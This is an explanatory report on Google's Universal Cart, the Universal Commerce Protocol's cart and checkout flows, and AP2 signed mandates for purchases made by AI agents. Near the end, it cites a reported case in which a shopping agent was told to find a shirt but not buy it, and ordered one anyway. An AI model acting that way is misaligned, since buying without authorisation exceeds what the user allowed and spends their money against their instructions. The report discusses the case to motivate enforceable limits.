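A retailer can't assume that a newer version of the specification will work with older software. For example, the April specification puts the retailer's public keys in a field called "signing_keys", while the August specification puts them in "keys", so software written for one may not find the keys in the other.

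A retailer that upgrades to the August version should therefore keep a separate April profile and link to it from the main one. Otherwise, its server may reject Google's requests because they use an unsupported version. UCP has no set date for retiring old versions, so each retailer decides how long to maintain them.

### What happens when a shopper moves items

Google stores saved products itself until the shopper chooses to finish at a retailer's site, according to *购物车 API 实现*, a Chinese-language edition of its developer guide. This is simpler than what the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) allows. UCP's *Cart Capability* describes a cart on the retailer's server that a platform can create, read, change and cancel while the shopper is still browsing. If a shopper saved five products from one shop and later removed three, the shop could receive eight requests under UCP's arrangement but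 would receive none under Google's.

The drawback is that the retailer cannot correct a price or stock level each time the shopper changes the cart. Until the transfer, Google must rely on the product data it already has.

Suppose a shopper has saved two mugs from the pottery shop and a lamp from a lighting shop, and clicks the button to check out on the pottery shop's site. Google sends the pottery shop one request, which covers the mugs and leaves out the lamp:

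```
POST /carts

{
  "line_items": [
    { "item": { "id": "mug_blue" }, "quantity": 2 }
  ]
}
```

The first line asks the server to create a cart. The rest gives a product ID and a quantity but no price, because the shop supplies that itself. Its server looks up the mug, fills a cart and replies. Here is a shortened version of the reply:

```
{
  "id": "cart_481",
  "line_items": [
    {
      "item": { "id": "mug_blue", "title": "Blue mug", "price": 1800 },
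      "quantity": 2
    }
  ],
  "currency": "USD",
  "totals": [ { "type": "total", "amount": 3600 } ],
  "continue_url": "(link to this cart on the shop's site)",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-12T12:00:00Z"
}
```

UCP gives amounts in cents, so each mug costs $18 and the total is $36. Google sends the shopper to the link in "continue_url", which opens a page on the shop's site with both mugs in the cart. The shopper then pays as on any other visit.

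The transfer also corrects outdated prices. If Google's listing still showed the mugs at $16 each, the shopper would expect to pay $32 but see a total of $36 at the shop.

The $36 is an estimate, because the shop calculates tax accurately only at checkout and may leave out delivery until it has an address. UCP lets a platform send the shopper's country, region and postcode to improve the estimate, but Google's sample request does not include them. The sample also has no discount code, so a shopper who saw one in Universal Cart may have to type it in at the retailer's site unless the retailer applies it automatically.

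Connections sometimes fail after the shop has created the cart but before its reply reaches Google. UCP therefore requires a unique label, called an idempotency key, on each request. For ordinary web requests, Universal Commerce Protocol's *Cart Capability* requires the shop to store the key and its reply for at least 24 hours. If Google repeats the request with the same key, the shop returns the first cart instead of making a second one.

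The shop can also set an expiry time for the cart, as in the reply above. A shopper who bookmarks the link and returns after that time may find the cart gone. Google's guide doesn't say whether the mugs stay in Universal Cart after a transfer, so it's unclear whether the shopper could transfer them again.

### When a product has sold out

Because Google's stock information can be out of date, a shopper may try to transfer products that the retailer no longer has. If the pottery shop has sold all its blue mugs, it can decline to create a cart. Its reply then contains an error with the code "out_of_stock" instead of a cart ID, along with a message that none of the requested items are available and, in UCP's example, a link to the shop's website.

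UCP permits this reply but does not require it, and the rule applies only when everything the shopper wanted is unavailable. If the shopper saved a mug and a bowl and only the bowl sold out, the retailer could create a cart with the mug and attach a message about the bowl. UCP leaves the details to retailers, so they may handle this differently.

### Why later changes do not return to Google

Google describes the transfer as a "one-way population" of the retailer's cart. If the shopper adds a teapot on the pottery shop's site and removes one of the mugs, the transfer does not send those changes back to Universal Cart. The shopper also cannot use the transfer to bring a basket started on the shop's site into Universal Cart.

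UCP itself would also let a platform ask the retailer for the cart's current contents. Google's testing tool covers requests to read, update and cancel a cart, but Google marks all three as optional. Google's description of a live transfer includes only the request to create a cart.

### When Google sends the request

Google's guides have given two contradictory answers about when Google sends the request. In September, Google's *導入 Cart API*, another Chinese-language edition of the guide, said that Google sends it when a shopper clicks "Add to cart" for the first product from a retailer. The same page also said that Google sends it when the shopper chooses to transfer the cart.

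Under the current rule, as given in the edition available in early November, Google sends the request only when the shopper clicks the transfer button, and saving a product sends nothing to the retailer. This fits Rijo's November report that shops cannot see saved carts.

Google probably changed the guide's text shortly before the launch. Rijo (2026) noted in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that Google had last updated the guide on 5 October, ten days before shoppers began to get the cart. A developer using the September version might expect a request whenever someone saves a first product, and mistake its absence for a fault.

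### How retailers join

To join Google's programme, a retailer must first build its side of the system, then fill in an interest form and wait for Google to select it. Publishing a UCP profile is not enough. As of October, Google had not disclosed how many retailers it had let in.

Selected retailers get a UCP section in Merchant Center, which Google is still rolling out gradually in the US. On 16 September, about a month before Universal Cart launched, Southern (2026) reported in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* that Google was adding cart transfer and checkout tests to this section.

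According to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*, the retailer next runs tests in a practice environment and checks how its server replies. It then chooses which functions to offer and gives Google the location of its profile. Google reads the profile, which must list exactly the functions the retailer chose. After a final round of tests on the live system, Google's support team reviews the results and tells the retailer whether its account is live or what it needs to fix.

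Google's process is more restrictive than the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires. UCP's documentation describes "permissionless onboarding", in which any platform with a public profile can approach any business without registering first. The platform signs its requests, and the business checks the signature against the keys in the platform's profile. UCP also allows companies to require advance approval, as Google's process does. Retailers arrange by email to give Google the API keys, a kind of password for software, that it uses to contact their servers.

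Google has a good reason to test retailers first, because shoppers would probably blame Google if a button led to an empty cart. But testing also means that Google chooses which retailers take part, even though the standard is open to all.

### Why cart transfer takes less work

Google recommends cart transfer as the quicker way to start. The alternative is native checkout, in which the shopper buys on Google's pages and the retailer's servers process the order. According to Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, native checkout begins with a different request, which Google sends when the shopper clicks "Buy now" or "Checkout on Google".

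| What the retailer has to provide | Cart transfer | Native checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests its server must handle | One, to create a cart | Three, to create, update and complete a checkout |
| Payment on Google's pages | Not needed | Required |
| Order updates for Google | Not needed | Required |
| Merchant Center setup | Matching product IDs | Full product feed, product warnings and customer support details |
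| Agreement to the UCP Program Addendum | Not on the checklist | Required |

The difference is large because a retailer's website already collects addresses, works out tax, takes payment and sends receipts, and it still does so after a cart transfer. The retailer only needs to create a cart on request and provide a link that opens it. That may still take some effort for a shop whose software keeps each cart in the visitor's browser, because Google requests the cart before the shopper reaches the site.

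Google points out to retailers that cart transfer also lets them suggest other products once the shopper is on their site. But the shopper may have to enter a card and address that Google Pay already has.

Retailers can offer both Google's checkout and their own. Rijo described a mock-up in Google's help pages of a cart from an invented retailer called Everloom, with a "Buy now" button at the top and a button below it for checking out on the retailer's site. Google labelled the picture as a preview for reference only, so the real cart may look different. If the layout stays the same, more shoppers will probably choose Google's checkout because its button comes first.

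A third function, identity linking, will let shoppers use their loyalty benefits during native checkout. Google still listed it as "coming soon" in early December.

### Who governs UCP

A group called the Tech Council reviews proposed changes to UCP and controls its official capabilities, whose names begin with dev.ucp. Any company can publish an extension under its own domain without the council's approval, but the extension works only when both the retailer and the shopping service list it.

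Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair founded the council. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined by 24 April 2026, when the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) project announced the expansion. PPC Land reported that this filled ten of a possible sixteen seats.

Google is formally one of ten members, but it has more influence than that suggests because it contributes the most to UCP's code and has not handed the project to a neutral foundation. PPC Land contrasts this with the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to other software, which has moved to such a foundation. UCP's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so members who disliked Google's decisions could make their own version. However, retailers would still have to follow Google's requirements to sell through its cart.

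### Does Amazon's seat mean it will join the cart?

Amazon's arrival surprised people in the industry. PPC Land (2026) noted that the new members had held different, sometimes conflicting, views on how open this kind of shopping should be. Eight months earlier, Amazon had blocked the software that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect information from websites. Shopifreaks' *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join The Universal Commerce Protocol Tech* (2026) reported speculation that Amazon might now open its shop to other companies' AI agents, which would reverse its policy.

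A council seat is weak evidence of that. The April announcement committed the members to developing UCP and promoting its adoption, and did not mention the cart, which Google unveiled a month later. The list of retailers Google named at the October launch also doesn't match the council's membership. It included Walmart, Nike and Sephora, which had not joined the council by April, and left out Etsy, a founding member.

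The new members may also want UCP for their own services. Microsoft, for example, launched a shopping checkout in its Copilot assistant three days before Google announced UCP. In UCP's terms, Microsoft and Meta could compete with Google as platforms that send shoppers to retailers. Amazon could act as a platform, a business that accepts orders from other companies' assistants, or both. It would supply products to Universal Cart through UCP only if it acted as a business.

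Amazon's seat gives it a say in the rules and early knowledge of changes, which would be useful even if it never works with Google. If Amazon appeared on Google's list of retailers, or its shopping site had a UCP profile that listed the cart capability, that would be much better evidence that it planned to take part.

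## How a purchase inside Google works

In native checkout, shoppers pay on Google's pages. Google's example is an order from one shop for a $100 pair of running shoes and a $25 T-shirt.

### Opening the checkout

Shoppers must be at least 18 to buy in the Gemini app and must have an address and a valid payment method saved in a personal Google account, according to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*. They cannot use the app to buy alcohol, tobacco or other products that require an ID check.

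When the shopper clicks to buy, Google asks the retailer's server to open a checkout session, a temporary record of one purchase. Google sends the product IDs, quantities and a partial address (city, state, ZIP code and country). The retailer can use these to estimate tax and delivery without knowing who the shopper is.

The server replies with a session ID, the price of each product, the estimated tax, any fees and the delivery choices. In the example, ground delivery takes three to five days and costs $5, and express takes one or two days and costs $15. The reply also lists the cards the retailer accepts and links to its terms and privacy policy. The retailer's own terms cover the purchase, and Google tells retailers that shoppers must accept those terms during checkout.

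Retailers have to check their stock at every stage, because Google relies on them to report that a product has sold out. They must also check the delivery address, since Google doesn't block addresses they can't deliver to.

### Working out the total

If the shopper picks a new address, Google sends it to the retailer, whose server recalculates the tax and delivery charges. Google's guide includes sample calculations for a shopper who switches from Sunnyvale to Mountain View, both in California, and a simpler example for countries where advertised prices already include tax.

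| | Tax included in prices | Sunnyvale | Mountain View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $125.00 | $125.00 | $125.00 |
| Delivery | $3.99 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Service and recycling fees | None | $5.49 | $5.49 |
| Estimated tax | Included | $10.50 | $11.20 |
| **Total** | **$128.99** | **$145.99** | **$147.69** |

In the first column, the retailer adds only $3.99 to $125.00. Changing the address to Mountain View adds $1.00 for delivery and $0.70 for tax, or $1.70 in total. The amounts are illustrative, but American shoppers will see a layout like the last two columns, because US shops usually add sales tax at checkout.

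The retailer's server sends the first total in cents, as 12899. Computers often store decimal numbers in a binary form that cannot represent most of them exactly, so in many programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004. Whole numbers avoid this problem, so 12500 + 399 is always 12899.

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (its rules for checkouts) gives amounts in each currency's smallest unit. The number 12899 would mean ¥12,899 in yen, which has no smaller unit in use, but 12.899 in Kuwaiti dinars, which divide into 1,000 parts. Each reply therefore has to name the currency.

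### Why a language model does not set the total

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires the retailer's checkout software to be deterministic, so the same order always produces the same result. A language model may give different answers to the same question and can make arithmetic mistakes. Under UCP, the retailer's figures, rather than the model's, are final because the retailer is the legal seller and must apply the right taxes and show any fees the law requires.

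Google has to show the retailer's lines in the order it receives them, without merging or leaving out any. It may check the addition, but it can't correct the total. Suppose the server sent lines of 12500 and 399 but a total of 12989 instead of 12899. Google would have to show $129.89. It could not let software complete the purchase automatically, and should either reject the checkout or ask the shopper to review it on the retailer's site.

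An AI assistant can help the shopper choose products and delivery. Google's *Native checkout* explains that when the shopper decides to check out, the assistant passes the session to an ordinary Google page and takes no part in the payment. UCP makes an exception for purchases that use AP2's signed mandates.

### Paying for the order

The shopper reviews the order and clicks "Pay with GPay". This one click leads to two requests.

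Google first sends the retailer the buyer's name, email address, phone number and full delivery address. The retailer's server recalculates the total and confirms that it has everything it needs. Google sends the payment details only after that confirmation, and the retailer can then begin to process the payment.

A full address could change the estimated tax or delivery charge. Retailers can send a warning that the total has changed, but in UCP a warning does not stop a checkout. Google's guide does not say whether a shopper who clicked to pay $147.69 would have to approve a higher total before the payment went ahead.

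Google Pay supplies a payment token that stands in for the card details. The retailer sends the token to its payment processor, the company that handles its card transactions, and the processor charges the card. The retailer also receives the billing address, the card brand and the last four digits of the card number. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol, retailers do not have to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, to accept cards this way.

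A shop doesn't need a Google Pay button on its website, but its payment processor must be able to accept Google's tokens. PPC Land, in its report on Google's help page for retailers, called this a potential bottleneck because a shop whose processor can't accept them has to wait for another company to build the connection.

If the payment succeeds, the retailer replies with an order number and a link to the order. It must also send the buyer a confirmation email.

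### Following the delivery

The retailer's server now sends updates to Google, which shows them on the shopper's "My orders" page. Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* requires one update when the retailer confirms the order, a second when the goods leave the warehouse and a third when they arrive. The second must include a tracking number and a link.

Google groups products by package. If a pair of shoes and a T-shirt travel separately, the shopper sees two packages, each with its own status. Google rejects an update that is older than the latest one it has, so a delayed "shipped" message cannot replace "delivered".

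If an update fails because of a temporary fault, the retailer should send it again with the same idempotency key, to avoid duplicates.

### What each company learns

The retailer receives the shopper's details in stages, and Google learns about the order from the replies.

| Step | What the retailer receives | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout opens | Products, quantities, city, state, ZIP code and country | Prices, estimated tax, fees, delivery choices and accepted cards |
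| Shopper changes the address | New city, state and ZIP code | New tax, delivery charges and total |
| Shopper clicks "Pay with GPay" | Name, email, phone number and full address | Final total |
| Google sends the payment | Token, billing address, last four card digits and fraud signals | Order number and link |
| Goods travel to the buyer | Updates from its warehouse and delivery company | Tracking details and delivery status |

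The processor gets the token and the transaction details. If a guest opens a checkout and leaves without paying, the retailer can't email a reminder because it doesn't yet have the guest's address.

After a sale, the retailer has the same customer information as after a sale on its own site, and the same privacy laws apply. Google plans to let shoppers opt in to a retailer's marketing messages during checkout. Google keeps the order information on the "My orders" page indefinitely, unless the shopper asks to have it deleted.

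### The six states of a session

The retailer's server gives each session a status, which tells Google what can happen next. UCP defines six:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| incomplete | Something is missing or needs correcting |
| requires_escalation | The shopper has to supply information or approve something on the retailer's site |
| ready_for_complete | The retailer has everything it needs, and Google can submit the order |
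| complete_in_progress | The retailer is processing the order |
| completed | The shopper has placed the order |
| canceled | The session has expired or is no longer valid |

The checkout session for the shoes and T-shirt starts as "incomplete" because the retailer has no name or street address. When Google supplies them, the status becomes "ready_for_complete", and after the payment it becomes "completed". Nobody can change a completed session, so refunds and delivery updates go into a separate order record.

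A checkout session lasts six hours unless the retailer sets a different limit. A shopper who opened a checkout at 9 a.m. and came back at 4 p.m. would normally need a new session, with updated prices and tax, though the products could still be in Universal Cart.

### When something goes wrong

Along with each error, the retailer sends a severity that tells Google how to respond.

| Severity | Example | Next step |
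|---|---|---|
| recoverable | The shop does not deliver to this address | Google asks for another address and updates the session |
| requires_buyer_input | The shopper must pick a delivery time that Google cannot collect | The shopper continues on the retailer's site |
| requires_buyer_review | The order is large enough to need extra approval | The shopper continues on the retailer's site |
| unrecoverable | The only product in the order has sold out | Google tries a new session or sends the shopper to the retailer's site |

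The severity of a problem can depend on what else is in the order. If the T-shirt sells out and it was the only product, nothing is left to buy. If the order also includes the shoes, Google advises retailers to mark the error as recoverable, and the shopper can remove the T-shirt and continue. In the $128.99 example, the total would then fall to $103.99 if delivery still cost $3.99.

Retailers have to choose each error's severity carefully. If a retailer reports an undeliverable address but forgets to mark the error as recoverable, the shopper gets a blocking error screen instead of a chance to enter another address.

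There are several codes for card problems. The bank may decline the payment, in which case the shopper can try another card. A technical fault may stop the payment before the bank decides. The retailer may not accept that type of card, or may refuse the order because it suspects fraud.

When an order has several errors, Google should fix what it can before sending the shopper to the retailer's site. The Universal Commerce Protocol gives the example of an order with a badly formatted phone number, no delivery time and a value above the retailer's $500 threshold for extra checks. Google would correct the phone number, then use a link from the retailer to send the shopper to its site, where the checkout should open with the earlier details still in place.

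Safety notices can also lead to a hand-off. A shop that sells nut butter, for instance, can require its allergen warning to appear beside the product, with no way to dismiss it. A shopping service that cannot display the warning properly must send the buyer to the shop's site.

The April 2026 edition of Google's *Native checkout* told retailers to hand the shopper over for custom delivery scheduling. The current guide omits that instruction, and its sample treats a missing delivery time as an error that Google can fix. UCP still requires the hand-off whenever a retailer sets the status to "requires_escalation", so shops with unusual delivery arrangements should test what Google does.

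If Google displays "Something went wrong", shoppers may not know whether their payment went through. Google advises them to look in "My orders" and then check their email for a confirmation. If neither shows the order, the retailer did not receive it. The email can take a while to arrive, so anyone who buys again straight away risks paying twice.

### How quickly retailers' servers must respond

Google sets targets for the three main requests. The latest published figures, in the June 2026 edition of Google's *Native checkout*, match April's.

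| Request | Minimum availability | Half of requests within | 95% of requests within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a checkout | 95% | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Update a checkout | 95% | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Complete a checkout | 95% | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |

The last request has a longer limit, probably because the retailer has to wait for its processor and the shopper's bank. "Pay with GPay" leads to an update and then a completion, so a shopper might wait about 7 seconds (1 + 6) at a shop that only just meets the targets. A slow purchase could take 15 seconds (5 + 10).

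The availability target is fairly low. A server that was down for 5% of a 30-day month would be offline for 36 hours. Even the simplest purchase needs three successful requests, so if each independently failed 5% of the time, only about 86% of purchases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) would go through without a retry. Most large retailers probably do much better, but Google has not published their results.

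### Paying several retailers

Google's technical guides describe a more limited checkout than early coverage did. In May, the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) wrote that shoppers would be able to combine purchases from several retailers "in a single cart for checkout", suggesting that one payment could cover the whole cart.

Native checkout supports several products at once, but all of them go to one retailer's server in one session. That server returns one total, one order number, and Google Pay settings that name one merchant. The guides describe no way to split a payment between retailers.

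Shoppers will therefore most likely need a separate checkout for each retailer. For the handbag, sweater and lip gloss in Google's launch example, the shopper would pay three times and receive three confirmation emails. If each shop charged $3.99 for delivery, delivery would cost $11.97 in total, and each shop would count only its own product toward its minimum for free delivery.

Google could let shoppers complete these steps with a single button, though it has not described one in its guides for retailers. Its software would have to open three sessions, add up the totals for display and send each retailer its own payment token. But if the lip gloss sold out at the last moment, the other two purchases might already have gone through, and a shopper who wanted all three as a gift set would have to return them.

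### Embedded checkout

Some products need choices that Google's standard pages cannot handle. For these, a retailer can add embedded checkout, which shows the retailer's own checkout page in a frame inside Google's page. Embedded checkout is optional, but retailers must still build native checkout, according to Google's *Checkout Integration*. Google wants this partly because AI agents could later use native checkout without a page designed for people.

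Google's *Embedded checkout* sets out how the two pages work together:

1. Google loads the retailer's page and lists the tasks it can take over, such as choosing a saved address or paying with a saved card.
2. The retailer's page reports that it is ready and lists the tasks it accepts help with.
3. It hides its own forms for those tasks and requests the details from Google when it needs them.
4. It notifies Google of any changes to the order and of the completed purchase.

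A fraudulent website could embed the same checkout page in its own and capture what the shopper enters. Retailers must therefore limit which sites can display the page and check where every message comes from. Google releases a payment token only after the shopper does something on the page, such as clicking a button, so the retailer's software cannot request one by itself.

The shop must also remove links that lead away from the checkout, except those for bank verification or outside payment services. The page has to work in a temporary private session, so a shopper already signed in to the shop's site may have to sign in again.

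Google recommends embedded checkout for customised products but bars custom designs from the "Buy now" button. A shop that engraves jewellery may want to ask Google which rule applies before building the embedded version.

### Linking a loyalty account

According to Google, a shopper who clicks "Buy" may see a request to link an account at the shop. The shopper reviews the permissions, signs in to the shop or creates an account, and approves the link. Shoppers can review and change these connections later in Google's settings.

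Linking a shopper's retailer account to Google lets Google manage checkouts and read orders on the shopper's behalf. The link uses OAuth 2.0, a common method for giving one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. Google's *Identity linking* requires retailers that don't offer account linking to let people buy as guests.

Linking also lets the retailer identify the shopper earlier. The retailer receives a guest's name only after the guest clicks "Pay with GPay". For a linked shopper, Google sends an access token with every checkout request, including the first, so the retailer can apply a member price from the start.

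Some benefits depend on the payment card. Suppose a shop takes 10% off $125.00 of goods for people who use its store card. With $3.99 delivery, the total would fall from $128.99 to $116.49. If the shopper then tried to pay with another card, UCP would require the shop to stop the order. The shopper could switch to the store card or pay the full $128.99.

It isn't clear how many people can link accounts yet. Google's help page for Gemini users gives the steps as if the feature were available at participating shops, but its page for retailers still described it as upcoming. A few early partners may have it already.

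### Affirm and Klarna

Affirm and Klarna let people pay for purchases over time. The lender typically pays the shop, then collects instalments from the buyer. If a lender split $128.99 into four payments, three would be $32.25 and one would be $32.24.

Neither option appears in Google's current instructions for native checkout, where the sample payment settings list only cards. Google says on its help page for retailers that the feature uses ordinary card numbers saved in Google Wallet and that more payment methods may follow.

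Unofficial guides disagree about whether the two lenders were available in May 2026. *What Google Announced (May 19-20, 2026)* listed both as coming "soon", while a reference page on the Universal Commerce Protocol describes them as part of Google Pay "since May 2026". That page gives the same date for Universal Cart, which launched in October, so it appears to date features from their announcement. On this evidence, shoppers may not be able to pay in instalments when they buy through the cart.

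### Returns, disputes and fraud

Shoppers go to the retailer to cancel an order, return a product or report a fault. Deleting an order from "My orders" only removes it from the list and does not stop the delivery or produce a refund.

When the retailer accepts a return or pays a refund, it sends Google an update so that the page shows the right status. If the buyer sends back the T-shirt but keeps the shoes, the shirt moves to a separate part of the page. Google also recommends that retailers report disputed charges. The retailer's processor took the payment, so the customer's bank would normally pursue a dispute through the processor, without involving Google.

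Retailers also run their own fraud checks and can reject orders they find suspicious. Google sends them the buyer's IP address, and its sample request has fields for the results of checks on the billing address and the card's security code.

Google Pay can send a card number with a one-time code, which is good evidence that the cardholder's own device approved the purchase. But Google says that UCP checkouts on its AI services use only the saved card number, even if the retailer's settings allow both methods. Under card network rules, the seller usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase if the bank has not verified the buyer. The fraud signals include a field for this verification, so the retailer may be able to identify riskier orders before shipping them.

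## Purchases made by an AI agent

In Universal Cart's native checkout, the shopper picks a product and clicks to pay. Other Google features automate more of the purchase, and in May 2026 Google described agents that would make purchases on their own once a shopper's conditions were met.

| Arrangement | What the shopper does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming each purchase | Reviews the order and clicks to pay | Available in Universal Cart at retailers with native checkout |
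| Setting a target price | Waits for an alert, then reviews the order and taps "Buy for me with GPay" | Available in the US in spring 2026, and probably still running |
| Setting limits in advance | Tells an agent what to buy and how much to spend, then does nothing more | Announced in May, with no clear evidence that shoppers can use it |

Google's personal agent, launched as Gemini Spark and now called Tasks, comes close to the third arrangement. It can search for a product and place an order within a budget, but Google designed it to ask the user before buying.

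### Buying at a target price

"Buy for me with GPay" is an extension of Google's price tracking. Suppose a shopper sets a target of $120 for running shoes that cost $140. When the price falls to $120 or less, Google sends an alert. The shopper opens a page showing the old and new prices, the delivery address and the card, and approves the purchase. An AI agent then goes to the retailer's website, checks the price and pays with Google Pay.

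The target applies only to the price of the shoes. If that price drops to $118 and the retailer adds $4 for delivery and 8% sales tax on the shoes, the total is $131.44. Google shows an estimated total before the shopper approves anything, and the agent may not pay more than the total the shopper confirmed. If the price has gone up by the time the agent reaches the checkout, the purchase fails and the shopper pays nothing, but if it has gone down, the agent goes ahead with the purchase.

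This leaves the agent very little to decide. It can't pick a different pair of shoes or decide that $125 is close enough. It also can't act while the shopper is asleep, so a discount that lasts only a few hours may end before they see the alert.

In March 2026 the feature worked only in English, at selected US retailers that accepted Google Pay. It did not support promo codes or loyalty rewards. A shopper with a 15% code for the $118 shoes would have paid less by buying them directly, at $100.30 before tax and delivery. Google told shoppers to contact Google for help if the agent bought the wrong item.

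### Has AP2 reached Gemini Spark?

Google introduced Spark in May as an agent that carries out longer jobs for its user, and promised that it would be the first Google product to use AP2. In July, Google opened Spark to US subscribers of its AI Pro plan and to AI Ultra subscribers in most other countries (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). It renamed the agent Tasks in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*).

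AP2 arrived on 17 November, six months after Google promised it. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, posted that day, Woodward (2026) announced free access to Tasks in six countries and further features "starting in the U.S." According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini pays through AP2 with card tokens, and users can set a hard spending cap beforehand. Google worked on the tokens with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, although Owen's *What free Gemini Tasks means for your workday* (2026) listed American Express cards as "coming soon".

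Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who wrote the post, described using Tasks to buy a USB-C charger. Gemini compared several models, asked about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code and paid with Google Pay. This example is a single successful purchase, chosen by the company that sells the service. Google acknowledged that Tasks still makes mistakes, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, noted that it sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

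The user probably has to approve most purchases. Newsroom America reported that Gemini is designed to pause before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", and Steele reported that it needs a person's approval before giving out payment details. However, Owen described a setting that lets users mark routine actions as "Always allow", without making clear whether a purchase can count as routine. If it can, some people may already be letting Gemini buy things unattended. Otherwise, the spending cap is a second check on orders that the user still confirms, and Google has yet to deliver the unattended purchases it described in May.

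The payments also appear to be limited to the United States. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new Google Wallet page that shows people what Gemini has bought for them and requires a US payment profile. On 3 December, Google extended Tasks to 184 more markets, but not to Europe. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) mentions purchases among the things Tasks can do, but does not report that AP2 payments expanded with it.

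Tasks and Universal Cart are still largely separate. Google said in November that it would next integrate UCP into Gemini, presumably meaning the agent, since the Gemini app already had UCP checkout for ordinary purchases. For now the agent has to use retailers' websites, and some companies don't want it there. Steele cited Amazon, which has blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site, and United Airlines, which restricts AI agents' access to its platform.

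### How AP2 records a purchase

AP2 is open source. Fortune (2025) reported that it supports credit cards, debit cards and stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that track the value of another asset, such as the dollar. The protocol centres on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a purchaser authorised.

Mandates depend on two common techniques, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature makes it possible to tell whether someone has altered a record. UCP also uses signatures to show who sent a message. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one.

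Suppose a shopper asks an agent for running shoes and allows it to spend up to $120 in total. The agent finds a pair for $105. Delivery costs $4 and tax is $8.40, so the order comes to $117.40. The Universal Commerce Protocol describes how AP2 would handle the purchase:

1. The retailer announces in its UCP profile that it supports AP2.
2. The agent's platform, such as Google, opens a checkout and signals that it wants to use AP2.
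3. The retailer's server sends back the order and signs it. The signature covers the shoes, the $117.40 total and the rest of the checkout.
4. Once the shopper consents, the platform creates two mandates. The checkout mandate contains a hash of the order, and the payment mandate contains the authorisation to pay for it.
5. The platform sends both mandates to the retailer.
6. The retailer verifies the checkout mandate. Its payment processor verifies the payment mandate.
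7. If both are valid, the processor takes the payment and the retailer confirms the order.

The retailer can compare the hash with the order it signed, and the processor can confirm that the shopper authorised this payment. The payment mandate uses a format designed to let its holder reveal some details and withhold others, so in principle the processor could approve the $117.40 payment without learning that it was for shoes.

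The hash also makes a stolen mandate much less useful. A thief who copied the payment mandate could not use it to buy a $900 television, because the television's checkout would have a different hash.

The fourth step is easy when the shopper is looking at the order. For unattended purchases, the shopper has to consent in advance. In the first version of AP2, the shopper did this by signing an "intent mandate", which contained instructions such as the kind of product and the highest acceptable price. The agent could then approve an order that met those conditions.

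A purchase through Tasks may not follow all seven steps today, because the retailer's signature comes from a UCP checkout, which Google has not yet connected to the agent. Ordinary purchases from Universal Cart use the simpler process described earlier, with a Google Pay token and the shopper's own click.

### If the price changes after signing

A retailer could change the price of the shoes between signing the order and receiving the mandates. The table shows four possibilities, with delivery still at $4 and tax at 8% of their price.

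| Price of the shoes | Total | Do the mandates match the new order? | Could the agent approve a new one within $120? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 (no change) | $117.40 | Yes | Not needed |
| $107 | $119.56 | No | Yes |
| $112 | $124.96 | No | No |
| $100 | $112.00 | No | Yes |

If the item's price rises to $112, the retailer cannot use the existing mandates to charge the extra $7.56. They contain the hash of an order for $117.40, so they don't match one for $124.96. The retailer can honour the original price, or sign a new order and ask for new mandates. The agent would have to refuse the new order because it exceeds the limit, which only the shopper could raise.

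If the price rises to $107, the mandates also can't be used for the new order, even though the new total of $119.56 is within the budget. If the shopper had authorised unattended purchases, the agent could approve the new total itself. Otherwise it would have to ask again. The same happens if the price drops to $100, because a hash shows only that two orders differ, not which is the better deal. "Buy for me with GPay" is more convenient in this case, since it accepts a lower price without a second confirmation.

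The retailer's signature also helps the shopper. If the retailer later claimed that the shoes had always cost $112, the shopper would have signed proof of the $105 offer. Whether the retailer had to honour that offer would depend on its terms and on contract law. The signature doesn't guarantee that the shoes will stay in stock.

### What a mandate proves

In a dispute over the shoes, the mandates would be good evidence that the platform recorded consent to the order, the price and the retailer. In May, Google said this would help with returns, for example, because the shopper and the retailer could refer to the same record.

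But the platform creates the mandates, so they are only as reliable as the way it obtains consent. The signatures might all be valid even if a child approved the order on the shopper's unlocked phone, or if faulty software treated "find me some shoes" as permission to buy them.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel examines a case where a person asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the person's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

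This can happen because people often give an application lasting access to an account. A permission that someone approved weeks ago may still let the agent check out today, and the retailer cannot see that today's instruction was only to search. Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, the limits might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or pass spending power to another agent. The user would approve the limits before the agent started.

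AP2 provides part of this by tying a payment to one order. A retailer that required a valid checkout mandate for agents' orders would have rejected the shirt order, unless the agent's platform had wrongly created a mandate for it. An order that fits the limits but not the shopper's wishes is a harder problem. If the shopper wanted road-running shoes and the agent bought trail shoes for $117.40, both mandates would pass every check.

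A mandate also cannot show whether the agent compared the alternatives sensibly or whether a seller misled it. Evidence on those questions comes from experiments with other shopping agents. The three experiments below all used simulated purchases, and none tested Universal Cart or Tasks.

### How agents choose products

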